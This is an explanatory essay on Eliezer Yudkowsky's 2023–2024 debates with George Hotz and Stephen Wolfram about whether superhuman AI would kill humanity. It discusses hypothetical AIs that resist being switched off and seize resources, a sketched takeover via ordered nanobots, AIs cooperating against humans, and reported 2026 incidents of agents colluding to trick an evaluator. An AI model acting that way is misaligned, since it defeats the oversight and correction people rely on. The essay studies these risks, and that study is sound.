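# Eliezer Yudkowsky's public debates on AI extinction risk, 2023 to 2024

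## Yudkowsky's argument and his turn to podcasts in 2023

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American decision theorist and writer who argues that superhuman AI, if anyone builds it with methods like today's, will kill every human being. He skipped high school and university and taught himself the probability and decision theory he uses. *Time* magazine said he had worked on the problem since 2001 and called him "widely regarded as a founder of the field" in its note to his article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (Yudkowsky, 2023). He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2013) described it as Yudkowsky's brainchild and said it was founded in 2000.

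In 2023 and 2024 Yudkowsky defended his view in long recorded conversations with people who doubted it, most notably the hacker and entrepreneur George Hotz and the physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram. These conversations tended to jump between stock examples, so listeners rarely heard the argument in order.

### The argument, step by step

Yudkowsky's argument begins with the capability of superintelligence (ASI), meaning an AI that far surpasses humans at nearly every mental task. On the cryptocurrency podcast *Bankless* in February 2023, he explained the idea through share prices and chess. An ordinary investor who thinks the market has mispriced Microsoft is almost always wrong, because the price already reflects whatever he knows. Someone who thinks he sees a better move than the chess program Stockfish is wrong too. ASI would have the same advantage over all of humanity,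 on every subject at once. The chess example also shows that a person can predict a result without predicting the moves, since anyone who plays Stockfish can tell that it will win without knowing where it will move its queen.

Yudkowsky sees no reason for machines to stop at the human level. Go programs went from matching professionals to beating the world champion in about a year. Yudkowsky had bet money on the human champion, he told the writer Sam Harris in *AI: Racing Toward the Brink* (MIRI's transcript, 2018). A later program, AlphaGo Zero, learned the game in three days without studying human play. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) says that scaling up an AI is easier than "expanding the human birth canal".

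Orthogonality is the claim that a mind of any level of intelligence can have almost any goal, so great ability does not bring good aims with it. A "goal" here is whatever a system steers towards, whether or not it feels anything. Yudkowsky pictures all possible minds as a giant sphere with humanity in one tiny corner. The sphere also contains minds kinder than ours, but nobody knows how to pick one out. His best-known illustration is an AI that fills the universe with paperclips. In the popular retelling, a factory owner orders paperclips and the machine obeys too well. In the version he gave Harris, nobody asks for paperclips. The developers try to instil a sensible goal, fail for technical reasons, and end up with a system that favours some worthless molecular shape. The objection that no company would be stupid enough to give such an order therefore applies only to the retelling.

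Yudkowsky argued that an AI with a strange goal would be dangerous because of instrumental convergence, the claim that most goals give a capable agent reason to gain resources and avoid being stopped. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the example of a machine with the job of fetching coffee. It has a reason to resist the off switch, though nobody gave it a wish to survive, because "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead." Humans are an obstacle to such an AI because they might switch it off or build a rival to it. They are also raw material, or in Yudkowsky's words, "you're made of atoms that it can use for something else". When one of the *Bankless* hosts suggested that nobody can know what happens once such an AI exists, Yudkowsky replied that he could at least predict that if people were still alive, there would be some other use for their atoms that the AI preferred. That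 reply assumes an open-ended goal. An AI that needed only a fixed amount of something would have less reason to take the last atom, though it might still want people out of the way while it worked.

The argument so far would matter little if developers could choose an AI's goals. Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, in both new and familiar situations, and Yudkowsky thinks current training methods cannot do this. Developers train a modern AI by gradient descent, which adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, a little at a time, until its output scores well on the training data. They do not write goals into it. His main evidence that this goes wrong is human evolution. Over millions of generations, natural selection favoured only the spread of genes, yet it produced creatures who had never heard of genes and who cared about sex and sweet, fatty food. In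 a new environment, these creatures still have those desires, but they use condoms and eat ice cream.

On *Bankless*, Yudkowsky concluded from a single example that no law of physics or mathematics guarantees that a mind will want what its training rewarded. That claim is modest and hard to dispute. His forecast that training will fail is much stronger, and he supports it by arguing that the task is difficult. He compares it to computer security, where programmers who doubt that the problem is hard do not write a secure operating system by luck. He doubts that anyone could get an AI to make even a cell-for-cell copy of a strawberry, which requires new technology but no moral philosophy, without wrecking the world as a side effect.

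The last step in Yudkowsky's argument is that a failed attempt at ASI would kill the people who could have learned from it. He grants that scientists could solve alignment with fifty years and "unlimited free retries". In ordinary science, researchers can be too optimistic and still try again. The founders of AI research thought in 1955 that ten people could make substantial progress on language and self-improvement in two months, and it took about seventy years. Yudkowsky also does not expect a smaller disaster to serve as a warning, and predicts that ASI will kill everyone before weaker AIs have killed a million people.

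MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments act aggressively soon. An estimate that high requires great confidence in every step of the argument. Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky's 2025 book listed three questions he had not settled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system arrives. The list does not include the orthogonality thesis, which claims only that a superintelligence with bad goals is possible, while the other steps depend on what engineers and machines will do.

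### Foom

For many years, Yudkowsky's version of this story included foom, a very fast jump in an AI's ability, usually because it improves its own design. A system good at AI research builds a better one, which then builds a better one still. By "fast" he meant "weeks or hours rather than years or decades", in a definition quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. He still described a version of this on *Bankless*, in which an AI crosses a threshold, perhaps by learning to write its successor, and emails orders to laboratories that make DNA and proteins. A paid stranger mixes the contents of some vials. Tiny diamond-like bacteria then spread through the air, and everyone dies in the same second. Yudkowsky presented this as a minimum, a plan that an AI no smarter than he was could devise.

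By August 2023 Yudkowsky was telling Hotz that foom was not a crux, meaning a disagreement whose resolution would change someone's conclusion. He argued that the size of the gap between ASI and humanity is what kills people, and that a slow climb eventually opens the same gap. He laughed at the suggestion that slowness would give researchers time to solve alignment. The change was partly tactical, since he also told Hotz that talk of AIs rewriting their own code strained belief and that his argument did not need it. But he was also responding to events. He had once thought self-improvement was necessary for very fast gains, and later wrote that AI had advanced a great deal without it, which he counted among the "weird" surprises of the future.

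Yudkowsky now sets out his position in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares, MIRI's president. The core argument is the one above, but foom now plays almost no part in it, and the AIs in the book's fictional scenario cannot improve themselves much.

Commentators disagree about whether the argument still holds after that cut. Clara Collier, reviewing the book in *Asterisk* magazine, called foom "load-bearing for everything that follows". She argued that if progress is continuous, people get more than one chance. Experience with chatbots gives that some support, since developers have released flawed models, watched them misbehave and corrected the next ones. In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, the alignment researcher Max Harms (2025) compared the problem to deflecting an asteroid, where earlier spaceflight would help but there would still be only one real attempt.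 Practice on an AI too weak to take over the world is similarly useful, but it isn't the same as practice on one that can. Collier replied that her wording had been too extreme, but she held that the book's scenario needs a "pretty radical discontinuity" between the first truly general AI and the systems before it.

Harms is right that there is still a critical attempt even if AI capabilities grow slowly. But slow growth does change the odds of success, and how much depends on how well lessons from weaker systems apply to stronger ones. The 90% figure is based on the assumption that they apply poorly.

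### The debates with Robin Hanson

Yudkowsky's best-known earlier debate, with the economist Robin Hanson, was entirely about foom. They held it in late 2008 on their shared blog, *Overcoming Bias*, and MIRI later published the posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools until it can suddenly emerge and dominate the economy. He compared it to Douglas Engelbart's team, which built the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in the 1960s to make itself better at building such things. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came to dominate the economy. Hanson concluded that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community and spread between rivals. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's people still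 had ordinary human brains, whereas an AI could use its output to improve its own design. He compared the result to the rise of humans over chimpanzees.

Yudkowsky and Hanson debated in person in June 2011, at a private event held by the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The motion was that whoever reached an intelligence explosion first would quickly control a much larger share of the new world than the pioneers of farming or industry had of theirs. Yudkowsky argued for it. They mainly disagreed about what intelligence is. Hanson compared it to whatever makes New York a better city, which is spread over countless details with no single part to upgrade. Yudkowsky compared it to a car, a machine with a design and a function. He argued that people who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others, and that nobody can raise a chimpanzee to be a scientist. Hanson thought brain chemistry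 or marriage patterns might explain the link between abilities, and he attributed the chimpanzee's limits to culture and the fact that few animals take orders. He conceded that scanning a human brain and copying it into software could cause a sudden jump, since an emulation does nothing until it is accurate enough to work, and then does everything.

Neither Yudkowsky's view nor Hanson's fits the language models of the 2020s very well. A single general design learned many skills, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view. But it needed enormous amounts of text and hardware, which fits Hanson's 2011 prediction that machine ability would come mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources".

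The audience voted before and after the debate. Yudkowsky's count fell from 45 to 32 and Hanson's from 40 to 33. Hanson wrote on his blog that he had "won" in the sense of gaining more votes, though both men had lost votes. The moderator took the twenty missing voters to be newly undecided and called the count a "highly unscientific tally".

The vote shows very little. The totals would be the same if thirteen of Yudkowsky's supporters and seven of Hanson's became unsure, or if all thirteen went over to Hanson while twenty of Hanson's supporters became unsure. Telling these cases apart would require each person's two ballots. One voter choosing the other way at the end would have reversed the result. Hanson thought the result reflected little on him, because contrarians usually win such votes. The motion was also not about extinction. Hanson said in closing that Yudkowsky's scenario had some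 chance of being real and that somebody should be working on it, so a listener could vote for Hanson and still worry about AI.

### From *Bankless* to the debates

Yudkowsky had spoken to general audiences before 2023, including Harris's listeners, but he mostly wrote for people who already followed the subject. He was on sabbatical when he gave the *Bankless* interview. He told the hosts, Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, that after twenty years of work he had concluded "we were all going to die" and felt burned out, so he had time for podcasts. The hosts had planned to start with ChatGPT and move on to cryptocurrency, but they dropped the rest of their agenda after Yudkowsky said that ChatGPT itself posed no danger and that the outlook for its successors was close to hopeless. They recorded a warning to listeners to play before the episode.

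The *Time* article followed on 29 March 2023. An open letter published that day asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Yudkowsky declined to sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He argued that AI had taken more than sixty years to get from a proposal to its present abilities, and that making a superhuman version safe could take at least half as long. Near the end of the article, he made his own demand, "Shut it all down".

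Adams had told his audience that he did not know enough to disagree with his guest. Later hosts and opponents were more willing to try. Dwarkesh Patel spent four hours on the *Dwarkesh Podcast* proposing reasons why AI might not kill everyone. The writer Coleman Hughes hosted a roundtable with Yudkowsky, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, which Aaronson posted on 29 July (Aaronson 2023, *Will AI Destroy Us?*). Yudkowsky debated Hotz on 15 August (Hotz 2023, *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky*) and spoke with Wolfram in November 2024.

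## The August 2023 debate with George Hotz

George Hotz and Yudkowsky debated for about 90 minutes on 15 August 2023, live on Twitter and YouTube. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel moderated and promised to "mostly stay out of the way", according to the opening transcript in Glasp's *What Are the Risks of AI Superintelligence According to Hotz and Yudkowsky?* (2023). Hotz had become known for unlocking iPhones and reverse engineering Sony's PlayStation 3, for which Sony sued him. He later founded the vehicle automation company comma.ai, and by 2023 he was working on tinygrad, software for building neural networks.

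Hotz accepted orthogonality at the start and agreed that an AI could improve its own design. He did not accept that an AI on a server farm could suddenly become powerful enough to kill everyone with diamond nanobots, and he asked for extraordinary evidence. Yudkowsky replied, as he usually did, that the gap between AI and humans matters, not how fast it opens, and asked Hotz how large a gap would worry him.

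### Timing

Hotz kept returning to the question of when ASI would arrive. He said politicians would reasonably want to know whether it was one, ten or a thousand years away, and that extra years would give researchers time to solve alignment. Yudkowsky thought the end point was much easier to predict than the date, and said nobody would know when ASI was about to arrive. The date wouldn't change what a misaligned ASI would do once it exists, but it does matter for Yudkowsky's remedy, international control of AI chips. Both men agreed that this sounded terrifying, and few people would accept it for a danger a thousand years away.

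Hotz predicted that artificial superintelligence would not arrive within ten years. He said machines might surpass humans at every task in that time, but that fifty years would not surprise him either. He cited his 2015 prediction that there would be no self-driving cars for ten years as evidence that he could make such forecasts. This was an odd example, since driverless taxis were already carrying passengers in Phoenix and San Francisco.

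On his blog the next day, Hotz supported his view with a calculation. He estimated the computing power of all the world's machines at 2 zettaflops (a zettaflop is 10²¹ arithmetic operations a second) and that of all human brains at 160,000 zettaflops. Machine computing power would have to grow 80,000-fold, or double about 16 times, to match that of human brains. Factories were adding about 0.5 zettaflops a year, so he assumed a doubling every four years, which would take about 65 years. But a stock that grows by a quarter each year doubles in about three years, so his figures imply a wait of about 50 years.

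Computing has grown much faster than that. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, short reports from a research group that tracks the industry, put the growth of AI computing capacity at 2.6 times in a year. At that rate, capacity doubles about every nine months, and Hotz's 16 doublings take 12 years. Machines would then overtake brains around 2035 instead of 2088. If capacity triples every year, as Epoch AI estimated it did in 2025, the 16 doublings take about ten years.

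Hotz's starting figure also quickly became outdated. By January 2026, the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of more than 15 million Nvidia H100 processors, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so those chips alone could perform about 15 zettaflops, compared with the roughly 3 zettaflops that all the world's machines would have had on Hotz's schedule.

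Growth may not last until 2035. The same chips draw over 10 gigawatts, and at that efficiency 160,000 zettaflops would take about five times the power humanity now uses, so chips would have to become far more efficient. Epoch AI also found that growth in newly added capacity had already slowed, from roughly 6 times a year in 2023 to about 2.5 times. The estimate for brains is even less certain, but a tenfold error would move the date of the crossing by only two and a half years.

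Current forecasts put ASI well before the crossing, which is not itself a date for ASI. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of that much AI-driven acceleration below 4%, so the forecasts can change quickly and could move back.

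The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was more cautious, and in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) he put the chance of such an automated researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He also reported that Patel, the debate's moderator, now expects superintelligence by 2030. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and AI experts had both expected too little progress. Hotz's ten years run until August 2033, so he could still be right, but his prediction looks much weaker than it did when he made it.

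### Companies, crowds and chess

Hotz argued that the world already contains superintelligences. He said that companies and governments do things no individual can, and that a person with a computer is far more capable than one without. Yudkowsky replied that outsiders can often point out a company's mistakes but could not point out those of an artificial superintelligence. He added that in a human-computer pair, the human still supplies nearly all the ability.

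They tested this on a 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on their moves over the internet. Hotz thought the crowd would have won easily with more practice. Yudkowsky said no group of humans could beat Stockfish 15, however much they practiced. So even if Hotz was right about Kasparov, adding people has limits. But chess leaves out much of what companies are good at, such as running thousands of experiments at once, so it shows only that a crowd can lose to a better mind, not how often that would happen.

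Yudkowsky then compared humans to planets. He said some AIs would be moons, which could help humans, but others would be suns, and no number of planets and moons outweighs a sun. Hotz asked why the suns would all be on the same side, and the two men kept returning to this question until the end of the debate.

### Nanotechnology and the brain's efficiency

About an hour into the debate, the two men argued about nanotechnology without making progress. Hotz called the design of diamond nanobots a hard search problem. Yudkowsky kept asking how he knew, and Hotz replied that Yudkowsky couldn't do it. Hotz pointed out that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, learned from measured proteins and did not work them out from quantum theory. Yudkowsky said that it had needed no new experiments, only existing data. When Hotz called self-replicating machines a pipe dream,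 Yudkowsky cited bacteria as a counterexample.

Bacteria prove that machines like nanobots can exist, but they are little evidence of how hard it is to design a new one. On his blog, Hotz compared the problem to cracking AES, a standard encryption method whose keys he assumed even artificial superintelligence (ASI) could not crack. But cryptographers designed AES so that a nearly correct key gives no hint that it is close. Proteins were not designed to resist prediction, and AlphaFold succeeded because known protein structures help predict new ones. Nobody has shown whether designing nanobots is more like predicting protein structures or cracking AES keys, and Yudkowsky said that his argument did not need nanobots.

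Hotz also wrote that people rarely program in formal languages such as Lean, in which a computer can check every step of a proof, because searching for a working program is harder in them. AI has since become good at this kind of search. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's program AlphaProof found proofs in Lean for three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But mathematical proofs differ from large commercial programs, so Hotz could still be right in his other prediction, that superhuman programmers will still write bugs because bug-free work is too slow to compete.

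He also said that evolution had brought the brain close to the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At body temperature, that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so at the limit it could erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Hotz said the brain performs 10¹⁶ operations a second, so at the limit it could erase about 700,000 bits per operation. How close the brain is to the limit therefore depends on how many bits each operation erases.

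| Bits erased per operation | Energy used, compared with the limit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 700,000 times |
| 64 (two 32-bit numbers) | about 11,000 times |
| 1,000 | 700 times |
| 70,000 | 10 times |

In the debate, Yudkowsky estimated six orders of magnitude, or a factor of a million, which is close to the top row. One viewer recalled Hotz estimating a single order of magnitude, which is the bottom row. Neurons do not do arithmetic on binary numbers, so nobody can determine the correct row by examining a brain. But 70,000 bits for one operation needs a justification, and Hotz did not give one.

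Hotz was right that brains are more efficient than computers. By his figures, a brain does about 300 times as much computation per joule as the AI chips in The Decoder's count. This difference affects electricity costs more than it limits what AI can do, because a one-gigawatt data centre has fifty million times as much power available as a brain.

### Would the AIs fight each other?

Hotz expected ASIs to fight among themselves, as humans do, and to take easier resources such as Jupiter before attacking people who would fight back. Yudkowsky said that ASI would move against humans first because humans can build rival ASIs. Hotz himself worried that AI would give people everything they ever wanted. He says much the same in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for George Hotz*, where he describes "amusing ourselves to death" as the most obvious end for humanity.

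Patel asked why AIs that had finished with the other planets would not then kill people. Hotz said that this would be a problem for future generations, and according to one viewer's summary, he put it about a thousand years away. Yudkowsky objected that exponential growth does not work like that, and Hotz's own blog supports his objection. Hotz wrote there of an economy that doubles every two years, "that doesn't sound like doom, that sounds awesome!" Everything humans have built weighs about 10¹⁵ kilograms. Doubling that every two years would use up a mass equal to Mars, Mercury, the Moon, the asteroids and Jupiter's moons in about 60 years, and Jupiter itself about 20 years later, within the lifetimes of many people alive today.

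Most of the argument was about whether artificial superintelligences could make peace with each other. Yudkowsky said that sufficiently smart agents would reach a deal instead of fighting, unless one side could exterminate the other. Hotz replied that the prisoner's dilemma makes such deals impossible, and called this the crux of the debate.

### The prisoner's dilemma between programs

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect (betray the other). These are the usual payoffs, with the row player's score first:

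| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores higher by defecting whatever the other does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. If both players follow that reasoning, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 by cooperating.

The result can change if the players are programs that read each other's code before choosing. The simplest cooperative program, CliqueBot, cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Two copies earn 3 each, and neither player gains by switching to another program. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that a single added comment in the code is enough to make such a program defect against an otherwise identical one.

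*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), which Yudkowsky co-authored, describes a more flexible program called FairBot. It cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can defect against it while it cooperates.

Two FairBots might seem stuck, each waiting for proof about the other. A result in logic called Löb's theorem gets them out:

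1. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".
2. FairBot's code says that it cooperates if P has a proof. So if P has a proof, P is true.
3. The proof system can read the code too, so it can prove step 2.
4. Löb's theorem says that any system able to prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P itself.
5. A proof of P therefore exists. Both programs find it and cooperate.

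The same reasoning does not lead to mutual defection, because FairBot acts on proofs of cooperation and never searches for proofs of defection. FairBots written in different programming languages can also cooperate. Their weakness is that they cooperate with a program that always cooperates, even though defecting would earn 5. Barasz and colleagues fixed this with PrudentBot, which also requires proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

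Hotz mentioned this work on his blog. He was "99% sure" that cooperation was impossible for two complex systems in the real world with limited time. He argued that practical AIs would be huge tables of numbers that nobody can read, so they could not prove such things about each other. He added that he would never want to show the other side his source code in a negotiation.

The time limit is the easier part to answer, because *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* extends the result to programs with limited computing power, which search only for proofs up to a certain length. But these programs are still short and readable, unlike a modern AI.

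A commenter on LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded, suggested a way around both of Hotz's other objections. Each AI could write a small, readable negotiator program and submit that in its place. The negotiators would inspect each other in a closed environment that revealed only the verdict. The AIs could then stay secret and unreadable.

Another commenter asked who would make the AIs obey the verdict. An ASI could submit an honest-looking negotiator, collect the concessions and then break the deal, with no court or police to punish it. Commenters proposed hardware that certifies which software it is running. In one version, an AI sends its rival a program that takes 10 seconds on a known chip and would take 20 on the fastest simulation of that chip, so a reply in about 10 seconds shows that the program ran on the real chip. This can show what ran on one chip, but the rival may own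 others. Hotz's case is much stronger here than on the mathematics. FairBot's proof works because the same program makes the promise and acts on it, which isn't true when an ASI sends a separate negotiator.

### What later experiments add

Language models can now play versions of this game. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed models the code of 239 strategies and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model was right 88% of the time, even without the strategy names that hinted at the answer. That accuracy is useful for predicting what a stranger will do, but it is far from FairBot's certainty.

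They then had copies of a model called Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other, rewriting them after seeing the opponent's previous code. Agents told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. In a simulation of which types would spread through a population, both cooperative and deceptive populations were stable in the prisoner's dilemma, but purely self-interested agents took over in a harder game about collecting coins on a grid. The programs soon stopped reading each other's code during play and settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. Tit-for-tat needs repeated rounds, and each match here had ten, so these results don't refute Hotz's claim, which was about a single round.

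Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, studied cases between full access to an opponent's code and none. They called full access a strong assumption, since real AIs may know little more than that they belong to the same model family. In their simulations, which used programs far simpler than a modern AI, cooperation rose as the programs learned more about each other. They checked their theorems in Lean, one of the languages Hotz thought too hard to search in.

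Besides the theory, Duclaux and colleagues cited incidents from earlier in 2026 involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents reportedly worked together to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to get information for others. If AIs already make sacrifices like that, Hotz cannot count on the prisoner's dilemma to stop them from cooperating.

Constant fighting among AIs would not obviously protect people either. The LessWrong post *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky* argues that AIs that cannot cooperate with each other are not necessarily friendly to humans. Hotz's supporters hoped that humans could play the AIs off against one another, perhaps by using weaker AIs that have no lasting memory and so could not join a conspiracy. Yudkowsky compared such plans to perpetual motion machines, in which extra gears only make the flaw harder to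 find. He argued that if none of the powerful AIs wants humans to survive, no arrangement of them will ensure that humans do. His comparison assumes that every powerful AI is misaligned, which people who plan to keep some AIs as reliable tools dispute.

### Verdicts on the debate

Mowshowitz thought the first half of the debate went well and the rest went badly, especially once Hotz turned to cooperation between AIs, which he had not had time to think through. Hotz often changed the subject after Yudkowsky's standard reply, even when the reply was weak enough to challenge. Mowshowitz also criticised Yudkowsky for insisting that superintelligent AIs would cooperate, which many listeners found hard to believe and his argument did not need.

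In *Thoughts on the Eliezer vs. Hotz AI Safety Debate* (2023), the security writer Daniel Miessler said Hotz lost, largely because he could not work out what Hotz was arguing. He faulted both men for never isolating a disagreement and settling it before moving on. He found Yudkowsky's case compelling but disagreed with him that there would be no warning. Miessler thought early AI attacks would probably be clumsy and visible enough to make governments act, because it is hard to succeed at anything on the first try.

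On LessWrong, *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky* credits Hotz with being right that timing matters, but faults him for treating an unknown date as a distant one. Its author did not think Yudkowsky argued skilfully either. At least one commenter moved towards Hotz, going from expecting human-level AI in one to three years to expecting it in closer to ten. Most forecasts from late 2026 fall between those dates.

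Another commenter complained that Yudkowsky had carried the whole burden of proof, because he had to defend a complicated theory in front of newcomers, like someone explaining general relativity, while Hotz needed only to find one step that sounded implausible. Another person defended Hotz's approach, replying that AI could also do serious harm that people can contain, a third possibility between "AI is safe" and "AI kills everyone." Extinction requires several things to be true at once, this person argued, so disproving one of them does refute it.

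That reply works only for steps the argument needs. Hotz spent much of his time on foom and nanobots, which Yudkowsky had said his argument did not require. Hotz would have done better to press him on whether alignment will fail, a step Yudkowsky cannot drop. The burden of proof also depends on the conclusion. Someone who says that extinction is nearly certain has to defend every necessary step. But a much smaller chance of extinction could be enough to justify restricting AI, and Hotz would have needed to show far more than one doubtful step to rule that out.

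## The November 2024 conversation with Stephen Wolfram

Stephen Wolfram left Eton and Oxford early because they bored him, and he had a doctorate in theoretical physics from Caltech at 20, according to Reason's *Stephen Wolfram on the Powerful Unpredictability of AI*. He later left academia to build research software, including Mathematica and the Wolfram Language. In his 1,200-page book *A New Kind of Science*, he argues that nature runs on very simple computational rules. He told Reason that he saw AI mainly as a further stage of automation, a view that also appears in the headline of The Decoder's *GenAI is just advanced automation, not a panacea or an existential threat*.

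Wolfram and Yudkowsky met on the podcast *Machine Learning Street Talk* (MLST). MLST's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024) came out on 11 November and lasts four hours and 19 minutes, almost three times as long as the Hotz debate. It was also gentler. Hotz had attacked Yudkowsky's claims one after another, while Wolfram mostly asked questions, many about what Yudkowsky's words meant. In the podcast's chapter list, the part on goals and alignment begins after two hours and 50 minutes.

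### Computational irreducibility

Wolfram kept returning to computational irreducibility, his term for a process whose outcome can be found only by running every step. In an October 2025 Q&A, he described it as a situation where someone knows a system's rules and still doesn't "get to jump ahead".

His favourite example is Rule 30, a cellular automaton, which is a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1 and all update together. To update a cell, look at it and its right-hand neighbour. If both are 0, the cell copies its left-hand neighbour. Otherwise it takes the opposite of its left-hand neighbour. A single 1 grows like this:

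```
step 0          1
step 1         111
step 2        11001
step 3       1101111
step 4      110010001
step 5     11011110111
```

The middle column of Wolfram's Rule 30 cellular automaton begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and has no visible pattern. The obvious way to find its millionth entry is to run the automaton for a million steps. In 2019 Wolfram offered prize money to anyone who could settle whether a much faster way exists.

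Other facts about Rule 30 are easy to predict. From step 2 onwards every row begins with 110, and every row ends with 1. Anyone can prove both from the rule in a couple of lines, without running it. So a process can be irreducible in its details and still have features people can know in advance.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop, and the same holds for most other questions about what a program will do. Developers therefore have no universal test that can certify how a trained model will behave. They can run the model and observe it, but it may behave differently in a new situation.

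A computationally irreducible system can do harm as easily as good. Alignment could still be possible, because engineers may be able to restrict themselves to systems about which they can prove something useful, as with the left edge of Rule 30. Irreducibility would also limit a superintelligence, which could not foresee everything and would have to run many experiments. But it would only need to predict better than its opponents, just as Stockfish beats every human player without having solved chess.

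### Successors and the meaning of "bad"

About twenty minutes in, the conversation turned to whether it matters if AIs succeed humans. Wolfram sees computation everywhere, in weather and rocks as well as brains, so he asked why human minds should count for more than the rest. According to a listener who posted notes during the conversation, he ended this part of the discussion by calling concern for humanity almost spiritual and unscientific. He argued similarly in a later interview about humanity's possible successors, The Trajectory's *Stephen Wolfram*, where he treated intelligence as one expression of a vast computational universe, not a human privilege.

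Yudkowsky fears that an AI with a more or less accidental goal would leave behind nothing that anyone could value, and perhaps no one capable of valuing anything. He doesn't insist that the future belong to biological creatures. If all computation is equally worthwhile, the future he fears is no worse than the present. But a hurricane is then worth as much as the town it destroys, which few people who say that computation is what matters would accept in practice.

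The same listener noticed that Wolfram had stated half of Yudkowsky's argument. Wolfram remarked that if people let computation do what it does, most of the results will be things humans do not care about, as in nature. This is also the point of the paperclip story. The other half of Yudkowsky's argument is that nobody knows how to steer towards the rare exceptions.

One listener recalled that Wolfram also tended to ask what "bad" really was when Yudkowsky said that AI would do bad things. The listener, who already expected AI to kill everyone, gave the fullest account of this exchange in *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion* on LessWrong. Yudkowsky wanted Wolfram to say that everyone dying is bad from a human point of view, which Wolfram apparently never did, and then to help work out whether it would happen.

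Yudkowsky's forecast that "everyone will die" is a claim about physical events, so it is true or false under any theory of ethics. A philosopher can reasonably doubt that "bad" has any meaning apart from what people prefer, but that doubt doesn't affect the forecast. Yudkowsky's demand that governments stop AI development does need a value judgement, but only the modest one that people would prefer to live. MIRI (2025) reported when it announced the conversation that he also objects to the phrase "AI risk", because nobody would speak of "asteroid risk" with an asteroid already heading straight for Earth.

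### An alien physics

Wolfram then suggested that an AI might perceive a different physics from ours. He argued that people think of space as existing all at once partly because of how fast they think, and that a mind running a million times faster might not think of it that way.

A person takes roughly a tenth of a second to register a scene. Light travels 30,000 kilometres in that time, so everything in a room seems to be happening now. A mind a million times faster would register a scene in a tenth of a microsecond, during which light travels only 30 metres. It would notice the delay as light crossed a large building, and might well describe events by when their signals arrived instead of by where things are.

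Wolfram still holds something like this view. In *Future of Science Technology QA LIVESTREAM March 6 2026 Transcript* (2026), he was asked whether new senses could open whole branches of science. He said they almost certainly could, and pointed to what the telescope and the microscope had done.

He also granted that such an AI would look to humans as if it were obeying human physics. The LessWrong reviewer thought this settled the matter for this conversation, since people can use their own description of the world to ask whether the AI kills them. That seems right, because describing the world differently doesn't change what happens in it. If anything, an alien physics should worry people more, because an AI that understood the world in ways they didn't could find ways to act on it that they wouldn't think to guard against.

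### What it means for a machine to want something

Yudkowsky and Wolfram spent most of the middle of the conversation on the word "want". Wolfram asked whether water wants to fall. He suspected that talk of an AI's wants was anthropomorphism, and asked whether anyone could tell from a system's behaviour that it has a goal. He suggested that there might be nothing to say beyond a mechanical account, in which each step follows from the one before.

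Yudkowsky means only that a system steers towards something. In the water example, water behind a dam stays there even if a short climb would let it run on to the sea. A hiker who wants to reach the sea climbs over the dam, and if someone puts up a fence, she goes round it. An observer can test for steering by adding obstacles and checking whether the system changes its route to reach the same destination.

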